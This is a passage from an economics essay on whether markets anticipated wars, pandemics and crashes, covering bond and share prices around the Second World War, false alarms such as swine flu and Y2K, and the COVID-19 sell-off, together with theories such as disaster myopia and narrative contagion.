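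German bonds sold off in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. French bonds began to slide in 1935. Polish bonds became more volatile from the spring of 1936, and Czech ones from the spring of 1938. From February 1938, shortly before Hitler annexed Austria, the pound fell against the dollar and the Bank of England began to lose reserves. Shares in the arms manufacturer Vickers rose fivefold between 1933 and 1936. In 1938 the shipping line Cunard did worst of the five large companies that Ferguson followed, which is consistent with investors remembering submarine attacks on passenger liners.

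The Munich agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, did little to stop these trends. Prices jumped afterwards, but mostly recovered what they had lost in heavy selling the week before. Ferguson concludes that investors had "priced war in" at least a year ahead and perhaps as many as three.

Many of these price moves have other explanations. German bondholders in 1933 had good reason to fear default even without a war, because the new government wanted to free itself of foreign creditors. Vickers would profit from rearmament even if the weapons were never used. According to American data, net foreign investment in the United States fell by more than $600 million between 1936 and 1938, when one would expect it to have risen if frightened Europeans were moving their savings to New York.

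Hélène Rey, an economist whose comments appeared with Ferguson's paper, doubted that such prices could reveal much about the risk of war. She pointed out that between March 2003 and March 2008 copper futures had risen by 413 percent, wheat by 314 percent and oil by 200 percent. Ferguson's indicators would have pointed to an approaching world war, but growth in China and India was a far more likely cause of the increases. She proposed counting how often the indicators had missed wars and how often they had predicted wars that never came.

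The beliefs of ordinary people in finance are also unclear. In October 1938 The Economist wrote that in recent weeks almost everyone in the City of London must have seen a "strong possibility" of war. But in January 1939 Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, still did not believe war was likely that year.

### Breaks in Zurich bond prices

A less selective approach is to first find the months when prices shifted, then ask what happened in them. Frey and Kucher (2000) did this in *History as Reflected in Capital Markets*, using the bonds of Germany, Austria, France, Belgium and Switzerland that traded in Zurich. Switzerland was neutral and left its exchange almost entirely free. All the bonds paid in Swiss francs, so foreign governments could not inflate the debt away, and prices mainly reflected the risk of default.

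For each country, Frey and Kucher took 36 months of data at a time and fitted an equation of the form

ln(price) = a + b × ln(last month's price) + c × ln(index of all bonds) + γD + random error.

D is 0 before a possible break date and 1 from that date on, so γ measures how far the country's bonds shifted relative to what the rest of the equation predicts. They moved the 36-month window forward one month at a time, noted where the evidence for a break was strongest, and then tested possible dates around those points. Because the equation removes changes common to all the bonds, they tested the overall index separately.

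| Bonds | Breaks before the war | Break at the outbreak of war |
|---|---|---|
| All | −5.6% (March 1935), +2.3% (October 1936), −7.7% (February 1939) | −26.4% |
| German | +8% (July 1936), −17% (March 1939) | −39% |
| Austrian | −46% (March 1938) | −46% |
| French | −4% (May 1936) | −25% |
| Belgian | −3% (September 1937) | −10% |
| Swiss | −4% (April 1933), −6% (March 1935), +7% (September 1936) | +3% |

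Some of the breaks match well-known events, such as Germany's return to conscription in March 1935, its annexation of Austria in March 1938 and its occupation of the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939. Other matches are strained. Frey and Kucher attribute the rise in Swiss bonds in September 1936 to goodwill from the Berlin Olympics, but Switzerland devalued the franc that month, which seems a more likely cause. They link the French break of May 1936 to the German army's entry into the Rhineland, which had happened in March. The decade had so many alarming events that a researcher could find one to match a break in almost any month.

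Several major events left no break in the series. The Munich crisis left none in any of them, and the Rhineland occupation left none in German bonds. Germany's surrender in May 1945 didn't leave one either, probably because investors had long expected it. German bonds had dropped 34 percent in February, when the Allies met at Yalta and agreed to divide the country.

Investors in Zurich seem to have partly anticipated the war. The index of all bonds fell steeply from late 1933, even though all five governments were still paying interest, and Frey and Kucher think preparations for war were part of the reason. But war was not fully priced in, since its outbreak lowered the index by another 26 percent.

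Nobody can calculate the odds investors gave to war from that fall alone, because nobody knows what the bonds would have been worth in a secure peace. If going from secure peace to war would have lowered bond prices by 50 percent, a final drop of 26 percent implies that investors had put the chance of war at about 64 percent. If the full decline was 30 percent, the implied chance was about 16 percent. Either way, Zurich prices had adjusted more before September 1939 than London prices had before the last week of July 1914.

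### What Nordic investors expected

Historians generally write that Danes and Norwegians felt safe until Germany invaded them on 9 April 1940. Waldenström and Frey (2006), in *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments*, checked this against government bond yields in Copenhagen, Oslo, Helsinki and Stockholm from 1938 to 1940. Their method treats a yield as a series of flat steps:

yield = average for the current period + random error.

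A standard statistical procedure determines the number of steps and their start dates without using any information about historical events. The table shows the steps in the Stockholm market, in basis points.

| Bonds | Spring 1939 | Late August to September 1939 | December 1939 | Spring 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +40 | +136 | +215 | +361 |
| Finnish | none | +864 | +2,083 | −1,298 |
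| Norwegian | none | +201 | +176 | +333 |
| Swedish | +8 | +60 | +44 | +15 |

Bond yields jumped in late summer 1939 after the pact between Germany and the Soviet Union and the invasion of Poland. They jumped again in December after the Soviet Union attacked Finland, and Finnish yields fell back after the two countries made peace in March 1940. Investors saw more danger to Denmark and Norway that winter than most historians have described. Frey and Waldenström (2007), in *Using Financial Markets to Analyze History*, likewise conclude that people partly anticipated the invasion of Norway.

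Before late August 1939, however, Nordic bond yields show hardly any sign of alarm. Neither Germany's annexation of Austria nor the Munich crisis produced a break in any of them. The procedure ignores any step shorter than a tenth of the data, or about 16 weeks in Stockholm, so it would miss a scare that raised yields for only a fortnight. Still, the lack of earlier breaks means that Nordic bonds offer little support for the idea that investors had priced in a war a year or more ahead.

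Waldenström and Frey also estimate how likely investors thought an attack was just before it came. They divide the yield before each invasion by its peak just afterwards, and get 40 percent for Denmark, 34 percent for Finland and 54 percent for Norway. These figures are too high, because a bond pays some interest even when there is no threat. If Danish bonds had yielded 3.5 percent in complete safety and 19 percent after an invasion, the method would report an 18 percent chance of war when the true chance was zero. A better formula is

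probability = (yield before − safe yield) ÷ (yield after − safe yield).

If the safe yield is taken as the level before the breaks in the table, this gives roughly 26 percent for Denmark, 29 percent for Finland and 39 percent for Norway. Even these figures may overstate what investors believed, since investors also wanted extra return for bearing the risk.

Yields also depended on who was lending. The German–Soviet pact raised Danish yields by 51 basis points in Copenhagen but 136 in Stockholm. In September 1939 Finnish yields rose by 62 basis points in Helsinki and 864 in Stockholm, so a researcher with only the Helsinki prices would have concluded that investors were fairly calm. Waldenström attributes such gaps between markets mainly to governments' habit of treating foreign creditors worse than their own citizens.

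### Did the First World War teach investors the right lessons?

Prices moved earlier before the second war than before the first, partly because investors remembered 1914 and partly because the second war built up more slowly. In 1914 a diplomatic crisis turned into a general war within weeks. In the 1930s Hitler broke one treaty after another for more than four years, so even investors with no memory of 1914 had plenty of warning.

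Differences between countries hint that memory of the First World War mattered. Denmark, Norway and Sweden had stayed neutral in that war, and their bonds barely moved until the last days of August 1939. Belgium is a counterexample. Its investors had the closest precedent, the German invasion of 1914, yet Belgian bonds fell by only 10 percent relative to other bonds when war broke out. Trading stopped when Germany invaded again in May 1940, and by the time it resumed in February 1941 the bonds had lost another 35 percent.

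Investors who applied the lessons of 1914 often bought the wrong assets. British shares rose 63 percent between September 1939 and May 1945, while the Dow Jones index rose only 6 percent measured in pounds. British government bonds also did better than American ones. American shares had looked safer because they were among the best investments of the first war and German bombers could not reach New York. Aluminium, whose price had tripled in the first war, became cheaper in the second because governments controlled prices.

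Barry Eichengreen, the other economist who commented on Ferguson's paper, thought that British shares did well partly because investors had already marked them down before the war. Americans, by contrast, may have underestimated the chance that their country would fight. If so, the comparison should start several years before 1939, and it is weaker evidence about whether investors had learned the wrong lesson. Lawrence Summers added that wartime returns are hard to interpret, because rationing of consumer goods may have forced people to save more than they wanted, and exchange controls prevented many of them from selling foreign assets.

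The advice to avoid continental bonds was sound for anyone who might need the money within a few years, but less sound over a longer period. The governments that stopped paying interest during the war all acknowledged their debts afterwards, although none made up for the missed payments. Frey and Kucher show that German bonds stood at 21 percent of face value in Zurich in December 1945 and at almost 100 percent ten years later. An investor in 1945 could hardly have counted on this recovery, because it was unclear until the currency reform of 1948 whether any new German government would honour the old one's foreign debts.

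## Alarms that came to nothing

William Nordhaus's objection to studying only major wars also applies to COVID-19 and the housing crash. Economists study these cases because disaster followed. Suppose investors face 100 threats and correctly give each a 10 percent chance of disaster. About ten disasters follow, and in hindsight, prices before each one look far too high. Someone who studies only those ten will conclude that markets underestimate disasters, although the investors made no mistake. Testing the investors' estimate requires counting the other 90 threats too. If disaster had followed 30 of the 100, prices would have been too high.

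Nobody has a complete list of threats, and a list of famous false alarms has the opposite bias. But some false alarms can at least show how markets behave when the worst doesn't happen, and whether investors had good reasons to stay calm.

### Swine flu and Ebola

The WHO declared H1N1 swine flu an international emergency on the last weekend of April 2009. On Monday 27 April the S&P 500 lost 1 percent and closed at 857.51, according to International Business Times' *Flu fears spur Wall St sell-off*. Airlines fell much further, with RNZ reporting losses of 14 percent for United's parent company and 16 percent for Continental. An Associated Press story in The Washington Times (2009) noted that investors remembered bird flu, mad cow disease and West Nile virus, which had disturbed markets only briefly.

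Jackwerth found no reaction to H1N1 in the odds implied by S&P 500 options, and Cheng found that the VIX, which is calculated from the prices of those options, fell throughout the episode. But shares were recovering from the financial crisis and had risen 27 percent since early March, so relief about banks could have hidden some fear of the virus.

H1N1 caused a pandemic, but a mild one. Investors who stayed calm in April were right partly by luck, because they could not have known then that it would be mild. Mexico was reporting about 150 deaths, and few other countries had enough cases to judge how dangerous the virus was.

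Investors had a better reason to stay calm about Ebola, which the WHO declared an emergency on 8 August 2014. The disease spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are already ill, so hospitals in rich countries could expect to contain it. On 26 August the S&P 500 closed above 2,000 for the first time (Huddleston, 2014, *S&P 500 closes above 2,000 for first time*).

Investors became more nervous when Ebola reached the United States. The Dow fell about 1.5 percent the day after officials confirmed the first American case on 30 September, according to InvestorPlace's *What You Need to Know About Coronavirus Fears and the Stock Market*. Elfenbein (2014), in *The S&P 500 Jumps 1.96%*, found that the index moved by more than 1 percent on ten of the 19 days up to 21 October, after three months that year without such a move. Investors were also worried about weak growth in Europe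 and falling oil prices, so it is unclear how much of this was due to Ebola. Jackwerth detected at most a mild reaction in option prices, and the VIX never rose above 27.

### The year-2000 computer fault

Many older computers stored years as two digits and might have read 1 January 2000 as 1 January 1900. Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, put the chance of a resulting recession at 70 percent, but the S&P 500 gained almost 20 percent in 1999 and ended the year at a record 1,469. It lost 1 percent on 3 January, the first trading day of 2000, although by then it was clear that power stations and banks were working.

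Short-term lenders took the Y2K risk more seriously than stock investors did. At the end of September 1999, when three-month loans between banks first ran past the new year, their interest rate jumped by roughly half a percentage point. The Federal Reserve also sold securities dealers options to borrow cash over the turn of the year. Lenders and stock investors may still have expected the same disruption, because a scramble for cash in January could ruin a bank while barely affecting the value of a share held for decades.

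The date passed quietly partly because companies and governments had spent huge sums on repairs, although countries that had done much less also reported few failures. Either way, the shareholders were right to expect that little damage would remain after the repairs.

### Cuba and the Cold War

On the evening of 22 October 1962 President Kennedy told Americans that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Dow lost 10.54 points the next day, its biggest drop in four months, according to Time (1962). That was still less than 2 percent. Gold in London rose to its highest price of the year, and speculators who expected shortages bought futures on sugar, grains, copper, rubber and cotton.

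In *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, Burdekin and Siklos (2022) compared how share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico responded to the Cuban Missile Crisis. American shares fell on 23 October 1962, but they had fallen further on several days in May and June, and Mexican shares rose that day. Burdekin and Siklos estimate that American returns were about 0.4 percentage points a day lower during the crisis than otherwise. They also report that uncertainty made the most negative returns much worse, but they measured uncertainty from stock returns, so this finding adds little.

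The Market Monetarist's *The Cuban missile crisis never happened* (2014) suggests that the danger was exaggerated, citing a flat S&P 500 over the thirteen days of the crisis. Dan McCrum of the Financial Times counted a fall of about 7 percent, mostly recovered before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, backed down. The choice of dates matters because the public learned of the missiles only on the seventh day.

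Even a flat market would not have shown that nuclear war was unlikely. Suppose a share is worth $100 in peace and nothing after a nuclear war, and the chance of war is 20 percent. The share should still trade at $100, not the $80 that its expected value suggests, because the cash a seller receives would be worthless after the war too. Burdekin and Siklos point out that a bet on a market collapse would have paid off only if the investor was about to die.

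The fall on 23 October therefore more likely reflected the risk of a limited war, such as an American invasion of Cuba. The commodity trades fit this explanation, because investors who expected the destruction of most large cities would have had little reason to trade cotton futures.

The peaceful outcome isn't much evidence that investors judged the risk well, because the world may have been lucky. On 26 October Kennedy doubted that diplomacy would succeed. American intelligence thought there were 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba when there were 43,000, and it didn't know that they had tactical nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. The president didn't know this either, so investors can't be blamed for missing it.

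The same goes for the Cold War as a whole. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and broke up in 1991. If the chance of nuclear war had been 2 percent in each of those 42 years, the chance of avoiding one throughout would still have been 43 percent.

Investors got used to alarms. In October 1964 China tested its first atomic bomb and Khrushchev fell from power in the same week, and Time reported that American shares dipped for only a few hours and had made up almost all their losses by the end of the week. Research that Burdekin and Siklos cite found that South Korean markets reacted to North Korea's first nuclear test but not significantly to later nuclear events. The weaker response could mean that South Koreans had learned the tests were harmless, or that they had given up on pricing a danger they couldn't hedge against.

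The Economist's *Investors ignore world-changing events such as war, missile crisis, nuclear meltdown* argues that ignoring such news is usually sensible. It cites a 1988 study by David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers, which covered almost five decades of major events and found that share returns were less than three times as volatile on the days of those events as on ordinary days. But ignoring every alarm will look like a good policy as long as the alarms are false. Judging the policy fairly requires a list of alarms compiled before anyone knew how they would end.

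### Selling on every WHO declaration

The WHO's emergency declarations come close to such a list. The organization created the system after SARS and, according to CTV News, had used it five times before COVID-19. An investor could have responded to each declaration by selling the S&P 500 at that day's close, or at the next trading day's close if it came on a weekend, and buying it back three months later.

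| Emergency | Sold at | Bought back at | Change in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 857.51 (27 April 2009) | 982.18 (27 July 2009) | +14.5% |
| Polio | 1,884.66 (5 May 2014) | 1,920.21 (5 August 2014) | +1.9% |
| Ebola in West Africa | 1,931.59 (8 August 2014) | 2,038.26 (10 November 2014) | +5.5% |
| Zika | 1,939.38 (1 February 2016) | 2,081.43 (2 May 2016) | +7.3% |
| Ebola in Congo | 2,984.42 (17 July 2019) | 2,997.95 (17 October 2019) | +0.5% |
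| COVID-19 | 3,283.66 (30 January 2020) | 2,912.43 (30 April 2020) | −11.3% |

The rule was wrong five times and right once. Ignoring dividends, interest and trading costs, the investor who followed it finished about 15 percent poorer than someone who stayed in the market throughout, even though the rule avoided part of the COVID-19 crash. In 2020 it would have looked wrong at first, because the index was 3 percent higher by 19 February.

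Most of that cost comes from H1N1, when the investor missed a rebound unrelated to influenza. Without that episode the rule loses only about 3 percent. Shares rise by perhaps 2 percent in a typical three months, and selling after the COVID-19 declaration saved 11.3 percent. At those rates the rule breaks even if about one declaration in seven leads to a similar fall. So far one in six has, so selling on declarations looks roughly break-even, though six cases are far too few to show more than that.

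In January 2020, though, an investor could see only the five failures. A longer list of past epidemics looked even more reassuring. The Wealth Advisor's *Here's how the stock market has performed during past viral outbreaks* (2020) gave the performance of the S&P 500 after 12 epidemics since 1981. The index was lower six months later in only one case, by 0.2 percent, and the average gain was about 9 percent.

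That average is more than double what shares normally earn in six months. Epidemics are not good for business, so investors were mostly looking at a record of bull markets. The list includes outbreaks of plague, cholera and measles that posed no threat to American profits. It also dates SARS from April 2003, when the disease had been spreading for months and a long rise in share prices was just beginning.

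Analysts still relied on it. Randy Frederick of the broker Charles Schwab expected the new virus to have a fairly small and short-lived effect (Sraders, 2020, *Coronavirus fears send markets plunging, erasing the Dow's gains for the year*). Fisher Investments, a money manager, pointed out that American shares had risen even in 1918 and 1919, and called the likelihood of a lasting downturn "exceedingly low".

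### The odds of a crash in late January 2020

Prices at the end of January suggest that investors were a little more worried than that. The S&P 500 closed at 3,330 on 17 January and at 3,226 on 31 January, a fall of 3.1 percent. FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives its level at the low of 23 March as 2,237. If the whole January fall was due to the virus, and investors expected a severe pandemic to take the index to that low, then

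rise in the odds of a severe pandemic = (3,330 − 3,226) ÷ (3,330 − 2,237) = 9.5 percentage points.

This figure depends on its assumptions. It becomes 25 points if investors expected a severe pandemic to push the index down only to its 30 April level. If they valued an extra dollar in a crash twice as much as in normal times, an actual probability of only 5 percent would explain the fall. Other news also moved shares that fortnight, and lower interest rates may have hidden part of the reaction to the virus.

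We can check the 9.5 percent figure against the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, none of which caused a stock market crash. Adding one hypothetical pandemic that caused a crash and one that didn't, as with the house-price data, gives a one-in-six chance that the next pandemic would cause a crash. An investor who thought a pandemic as likely as not would then put the chance of a crash at about 8 percent, and one who was certain of a pandemic would put it at 17 percent.

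So the market's reaction in January was defensible, though the odds it implied were towards the low end of the reasonable range. The main argument for higher odds was the lockdown of Wuhan. Investors who saw that other governments might copy it had reason to give less weight to the record of earlier alarms.

The rebound is harder to defend. By 5 February the index was back to about its 17 January level. Unless lower interest rates were supporting prices, investors once again saw almost no chance of a crash, even as cases kept rising.

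Cheng suggests that the quiet markets during H1N1 and Ebola may have led investors to expect the same from COVID-19. That might explain why VIX futures were cheap in early February. It doesn't explain why they were cheap in March, when investors could already see that this epidemic was disturbing markets.

Cheng's long-run test of the trading rule included H1N1, Ebola and every other scare since 2004, so the average profit already accounts for losses on false alarms. The evidence for the mistake therefore does not depend only on choosing an episode that turned out to be a disaster.

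## Disaster myopia, neglected risks and narratives as explanations of late repricing

In a few cases, investors seem to have underpriced the risk, even after allowing for the tendency to study only threats that ended in disaster. The S&P 500 stood at a record on 19 February 2020. In January 2007, sellers of insurance on AAA mortgage securities charged 9 cents a year per $100. British bonds rose in the weeks after the assassination of Franz Ferdinand. Economists and psychologists have suggested that investors forget old disasters, ignore some outcomes altogether, or react only when a story catches on. Each explanation sounds plausible after a crash, so we need to ask what evidence would count against it.

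### Forgetting the last disaster

In the 1970s large banks lent heavily to developing countries. By December 1982, four months into a debt crisis, nine leading American banks had claims on Brazil equal to 49 percent of their capital and on Mexico equal to 45 percent. Eight of the ten largest American banks had lent more than their equity to five troubled countries. *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (Guttentag and Herring, 1986) proposed that bankers suffer from disaster myopia, a tendency to underestimate the risk of a rare disaster more as time passes since the last one.

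The idea of disaster myopia is based on two rules of thumb that psychologists had found in experiments and surveys. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples, so it seems less likely as memories fade. Managers also have limited attention, so once a chance looks small enough, they treat it as zero.

Suppose a disaster that costs investors $30 per $100 strikes once in 25 years on average, a 4 percent chance each year. Just after one, investors put the yearly chance at 10 percent, and they cut that estimate by a tenth after each quiet year. At first they mark prices down by $3. After nine years the markdown is close to the correct $1.20, and from then on it is too small. After 22 years their estimate drops below 1 percent. If they ignore risks below that level, the markdown disappears, although the actual risk is still 4 percent a year. About four in ten quiet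 spells last at least 22 years.

Guttentag and Herring argue that competition can favor banks that make this mistake. A careful bank that expects to lose half its loans once in 25 years has to charge an extra 2 percentage points of interest a year. A careless rival can charge less and has a two-in-three chance of getting through the next ten years without such a loss, by which time the careful bank may have lost its customers.

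The theory predicts that people who experienced a disaster recently will react faster to a new threat than people whose last disaster was long ago. Evidence that investors worry less as a quiet spell goes on is not enough to confirm the theory, because sensible investors would also worry less. Guttentag and Herring concede in a footnote that standard statistical updating leads to much the same behaviour when disasters are very far apart.

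The two can differ when the record contains a disaster. Suppose there was one disaster in 98 years. Adding one imaginary disaster and one imaginary quiet year, as with the house-price data, gives a yearly chance of 2 percent, whether the real disaster came in year 5 or year 95. A myopic investor would be much more worried in the second case. This comparison assumes that the world has stayed the same. The assumption is reasonable for floods on a plain, but economies change, and an investor may have good reason to give less weight to a bank run from a century ago.

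Guttentag and Herring therefore accept that nobody can demonstrate disaster myopia, even after a disaster. They suggest looking for symptoms instead, such as a bank that has never collected information on how much it would lose in one.

### Stress tests built on a calm decade

*Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane, 2009) found such symptoms in British banks. Haldane, who was in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, wrote that the Bank and the financial regulator had asked banks to estimate their losses in a slump like the one then under way. Some banks replied that a new test would take months.

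He blamed disaster myopia partly on the banks' data. Their risk models needed large amounts of recent, detailed figures, and most of these came from the unusually calm years between 1998 and 2007. The standard deviation of British economic growth in those years was 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.7 since 1857. The models left out the older slumps, even if bankers remembered them. Regulators required banks to test themselves against a once-in-25-years slump. In 2007, the largest annual fall in output over the previous 25 years was 1.4 percent, but the average 25-year slump over the whole record was 3.8 percent. A bank could therefore follow the rule and still prepare for a slump less than half as deep as that average.

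Haldane also calculated how much this could distort the price of insurance against a fall in British shares. A seller who relied on the calm decade would have charged about 45 percent too little for protection that began to pay as soon as prices fell, and nearly 90 percent too little for protection that paid only after they had halved. These are estimates of a possible mistake, because Haldane assumed that sellers relied on the calm decade, and he did not compare his results with the prices they actually charged. His benchmark is also debatable, since it was a record of share prices since 1693 that includes the South Sea Bubble of 1720.

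### Memory and personal experience

Guttentag and Herring took part of their evidence from a survey of homeowners. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues asked 2,000 people in flood-prone areas and 1,000 in earthquake-prone areas about buying insurance, and found signs of both rules of thumb. Traders differ from homeowners, however, because a trader who underestimates the risk of a flood loses money to one who doesn't.

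Since 1989 the economist Robert Shiller has asked institutional investors and wealthy Americans how likely they think a stock market crash is. *Narrative Economics* (Shiller, 2017) reports that Shiller, William Goetzmann and Dasol Kim found that people gave higher odds of a crash if an earthquake had struck within 30 miles of them in the past 30 days. A nearby earthquake has almost no bearing on American share prices, so this is good evidence that recent frightening experiences affect how investors judge unrelated risks.

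The same survey found that investors on the whole exaggerated the chance of a crash, which fits poorly with disaster myopia. Crashes are rare, but people hear about them constantly. Disaster myopia is based on ease of recall, so it should predict too much fear of famous disasters and too little of obscure ones. It should therefore be applied only to rare disasters that people have stopped talking about.

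Market evidence is mixed too. Shares fell faster in countries that had experienced SARS, which fits the theory, but the Belgian bond market was calm in 1939 even though Germany had invaded only 25 years earlier.

Disaster myopia can explain why investors in February 2020 were slow to take COVID-19 seriously as a disease, since they had mostly forgotten the 1918 influenza pandemic. It is much less useful for explaining why they misjudged the virus's effect on business, because there was no earlier disaster of that kind to forget. The 1918 pandemic didn't crash the stock market, so remembering it would not have given them a reason to sell.

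### The state that nobody considers

*Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2012) assumes that investors mistakenly consider only the most likely outcomes, regardless of how long ago the last disaster was. It also assumes that many investors want completely safe securities, and works out what banks would sell them.

Suppose a bank owns a pool of loans. It can create safe securities by promising investors $1 each and keeping whatever is left over. There are three possible states of the economy:

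| State | Odds | Pool pays | Each security pays if the bank sells 60 | Each security pays if the bank sells 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 89% | $120 | $1 | $1 |
| Downturn | 6% | $90 | $1 | $1 |
| Recession | 5% | $60 | $1 | $0.67 |

If everyone considers all three states, the bank can sell only 60 safe securities, because the pool pays $60 in a recession. But if everyone considers only the two most likely states, a downturn looks like the worst possible outcome, and the bank sells 90. Investors pay $1 for each security. Each is worth slightly more than 98 cents after allowing for the 5 percent chance of a recession, so the mispricing is tiny at this stage.

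Then bad news arrives, perhaps the failure of a small bank. Suppose such news has a 50 percent chance of coming before growth, a 60 percent chance before a downturn and an 80 percent chance before a recession. The probability of a recession rises from 5 to 7.7 percent, and that of a downturn from 6 to 6.9 percent. A recession is now more likely than a downturn, so investors start to consider it and stop considering the downturn. A fair price for the securities would be about 97 cents.

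However, the investors bought the securities because they wanted no risk at all. In the model, they are so averse to risk that they value a security at the least it might pay, which is now 67 cents. They try to sell the securities and buy government bonds instead. Banks would pay up to 97 cents to buy them back, but if the banks have already spent or invested their money, the price falls 33 cents to 67, even though the news justified a fall of only about one cent.

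In this account the crash is so large because banks sold too many securities during the calm. Had they sold 60, the news would not have affected the securities' safety, and nobody would have dumped them. Gennaioli and colleagues show that the result holds even if investors don't overreact but judge all the odds correctly once the bad news has arrived, and even without borrowed money or forced sales. Extreme risk aversion makes the effect stronger, but they obtained similar results with a milder version. A pension fund whose rules allow only AAA securities might behave much like the investors in the example.

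The model predicts that sales of supposedly safe securities will boom before the crisis, that modest news will then set off a large fall in their prices, and that truly safe bonds will rise at the same time. It also predicts a deeper fall when banks are short of cash. A slow decline over years would count against the model, as would a crash confined to securities that buyers had always known were risky.

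Two earlier episodes fit this description. In the 1980s investment banks repackaged mortgages into securities meant to replace government bonds and designed to withstand the usual rates of early repayment. When the Federal Reserve cut interest rates sharply in the early 1990s, far more homeowners refinanced than ever before, and investors dumped even the best-protected of these securities. In September 2008 the Reserve Fund, a money market fund that savers had treated much like a bank account, lost money on Lehman Brothers debt. Investors then withdrew hundreds of billions of dollars from money market funds that held private companies' debt, until the government guaranteed the funds.

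### Did anyone neglect a housing crash or a pandemic?

AAA mortgage securities also fit well, since banks produced them in enormous quantities and their prices then fell suddenly and probably too far. The low-rated tranches fit less well, because their buyers knew they were risky and most of them became worthless.

In 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers put the chance of a housing crash at 5 percent, so they had not neglected the possibility. Gennaioli and colleagues agree that investors knew house prices could fall. They think investors did not expect prices to fall so fast or the fall to hurt AAA securities, especially CDOs, so badly. This is a fair reading of the evidence, but it makes the theory of neglected risks harder to refute, because after any crisis one can find something that people had overlooked. A proper test would have to name the neglected outcome beforehand.

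Foote and colleagues disagree with the model on a different point. They accept that beliefs about house prices were far too optimistic, but they don't think new kinds of securities had much to do with it. Americans had bought and sold mortgages for more than a century without such a crisis, and bubbles had formed in tulips and Florida land without AAA tranches. Their argument is convincing on why house prices rose. It does less to undermine Gennaioli and colleagues' explanation of why AAA securities crashed, because a belief that house prices would keep rising would lead banks to sell 90 securities instead of 60.

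COVID-19 raises the same question of what investors had neglected. Ramelli and Wagner first presented their study as one of "previously neglected risks". In the World Economic Forum's annual survey of global risks, published on 15 January 2020, the five risks rated most likely were all environmental. Infectious diseases ranked tenth by impact and were rated quite unlikely, so respondents seem to have judged the risk low rather than overlooked it.

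It is hard to believe that investors were still neglecting the virus itself by late February. Ramelli and Wagner found that about 30 percent of American companies' conference calls mentioned it by the end of the week in which the S&P 500 peaked. If investors neglected anything, it was the possibility that governments would close shops and offices across the rich world. Share prices before 24 February support this, since the losers were companies that traded with China. But banks had not been selling securities as safe from a pandemic, so the model's explanation for the depth of the crash doesn't apply here.

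*Neglected Risks* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) offers another explanation for why panic can follow a long calm. In its account, people judge the state of the economy by what seems typical of it. A few pieces of bad news don't change their minds, because good times still seem to describe the economy best. After enough bad news, their beliefs flip and a crisis begins.

Price data could distinguish this theory from ordinary updating. Suppose investors start with a 5 percent chance of disaster, and each bad report is twice as likely if the disaster is coming. After each of five reports, the correct probability is 9.5, 17, 30, 46 and 63 percent. If the disaster would cost $30, ordinary updating should lower the price by about $1 to $5 with every report. Under the theory, the price hardly moves for the first few reports and then falls all at once.

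The S&P 500 behaved more like the second pattern. It dipped in late January, recovered and reached a record while reports of deaths accumulated. Bond prices in Zurich before the Second World War behaved more like the first, falling in several steps from 1935. A sudden fall is weak evidence for the theory if the news was also sudden. Italy's lockdown, for example, could have led a careful investor to double their estimate of the odds of disaster several times over in one weekend.

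### Stories that spread like a disease

Shiller places the cause in stories that spread between people rather than in the individual investor. He defines a narrative as a simple story or explanation that people want to pass on because it stirs others' emotions or serves their own interests. Narratives can spread without much new evidence, and he thinks they help cause booms and recessions.

To describe the spread he borrows a model of epidemics from 1927. It divides a population into people who haven't heard the story (S), people who are spreading it (I) and people who have lost interest (R). The number spreading it changes according to

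dI/dt = cSI − rI,

where c measures how contagious the story is and r how quickly people tire of it. The story grows as long as cS is greater than r. In Shiller's example there are 100 people, c is 0.005 and r is 0.05, so at first each person passes the story to about ten others before losing interest. The number of people spreading it peaks when only ten have yet to hear it. If c were below about 0.0005 the story would die out immediately. A slightly better telling can therefore turn an idea that nobody repeats into one that everybody has heard, after a delay.

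Shiller's main example is the Laffer curve, the argument that lower tax rates can raise more revenue. Arthur Laffer is said to have drawn the curve on a restaurant napkin in 1974. Although the economics did not change over the next four years, newspapers rarely mentioned the curve until 1978, when a journalist published the story of the napkin.

If narratives explain late repricing, prices should follow the spread of a story more closely than they follow the facts behind it. Searches or news coverage should rise before prices move, or at the same time. Shiller warns that such a pattern proves little, since a crash also gives people something to talk about. He also notes that no controlled experiment has shown that narratives cause economic fluctuations.

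### Searches, news and prices in 2020

American share prices tended to fall when Google searches for the coronavirus rose. Ramelli and Wagner show that searches rose after 20 January, peaked around the end of the month, subsided and then surged from 24 February. The S&P 500 was at its lowest for weeks on 31 January, recovered as people lost interest, and crashed during the surge. The number of cases kept growing throughout.

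Conference calls show a different pattern from the public's searches. The share of calls that mentioned the virus rose from zero on 21 January to about 30 percent by 21 February, then jumped to around 50 percent, and by the second week of March almost every call discussed it. Shares climbed to a record while managers and analysts were talking about the virus more and more. If professional investors set prices, their conversations should matter more than the public's searches, and by that measure the story spread for a month without moving the market.

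Mamaysky (2023), in *News and Markets in the Time of COVID-19*, ran the most direct test. He sorted the 189,548 Reuters articles from 2020 that mentioned the virus into 12 topics, such as health, credit and central banks, and measured how negative each topic's articles were each day. These measures, together with totals such as the number of articles and new cases, gave him 18 daily series. He compared them with five market measures: the S&P 500, the VIX, risky corporate bonds, and two- and ten-year government bond yields.

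To separate the effect of stories from that of facts, he compared the wording of each topic with the Wall Street Journal's coverage of the 1987 crash and with the Federal Reserve's policy statements. If stories drove prices, topics that read like the crash coverage should have moved markets more, especially when investors were nervous, and part of the move should have reversed the next day. If investors were responding only to facts, the style of the articles should have made no difference.

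Until mid-March the results supported the narrative account. There are 90 possible pairs of a news series and a market:

| | 17 January to 15 March | 15 March to end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News helped predict the next day's market | 29 pairs | 9 pairs |
| The market helped predict the next day's news | 49 pairs | 34 pairs |
| The market's reaction reversed the next day | 17 pairs | 2 pairs |

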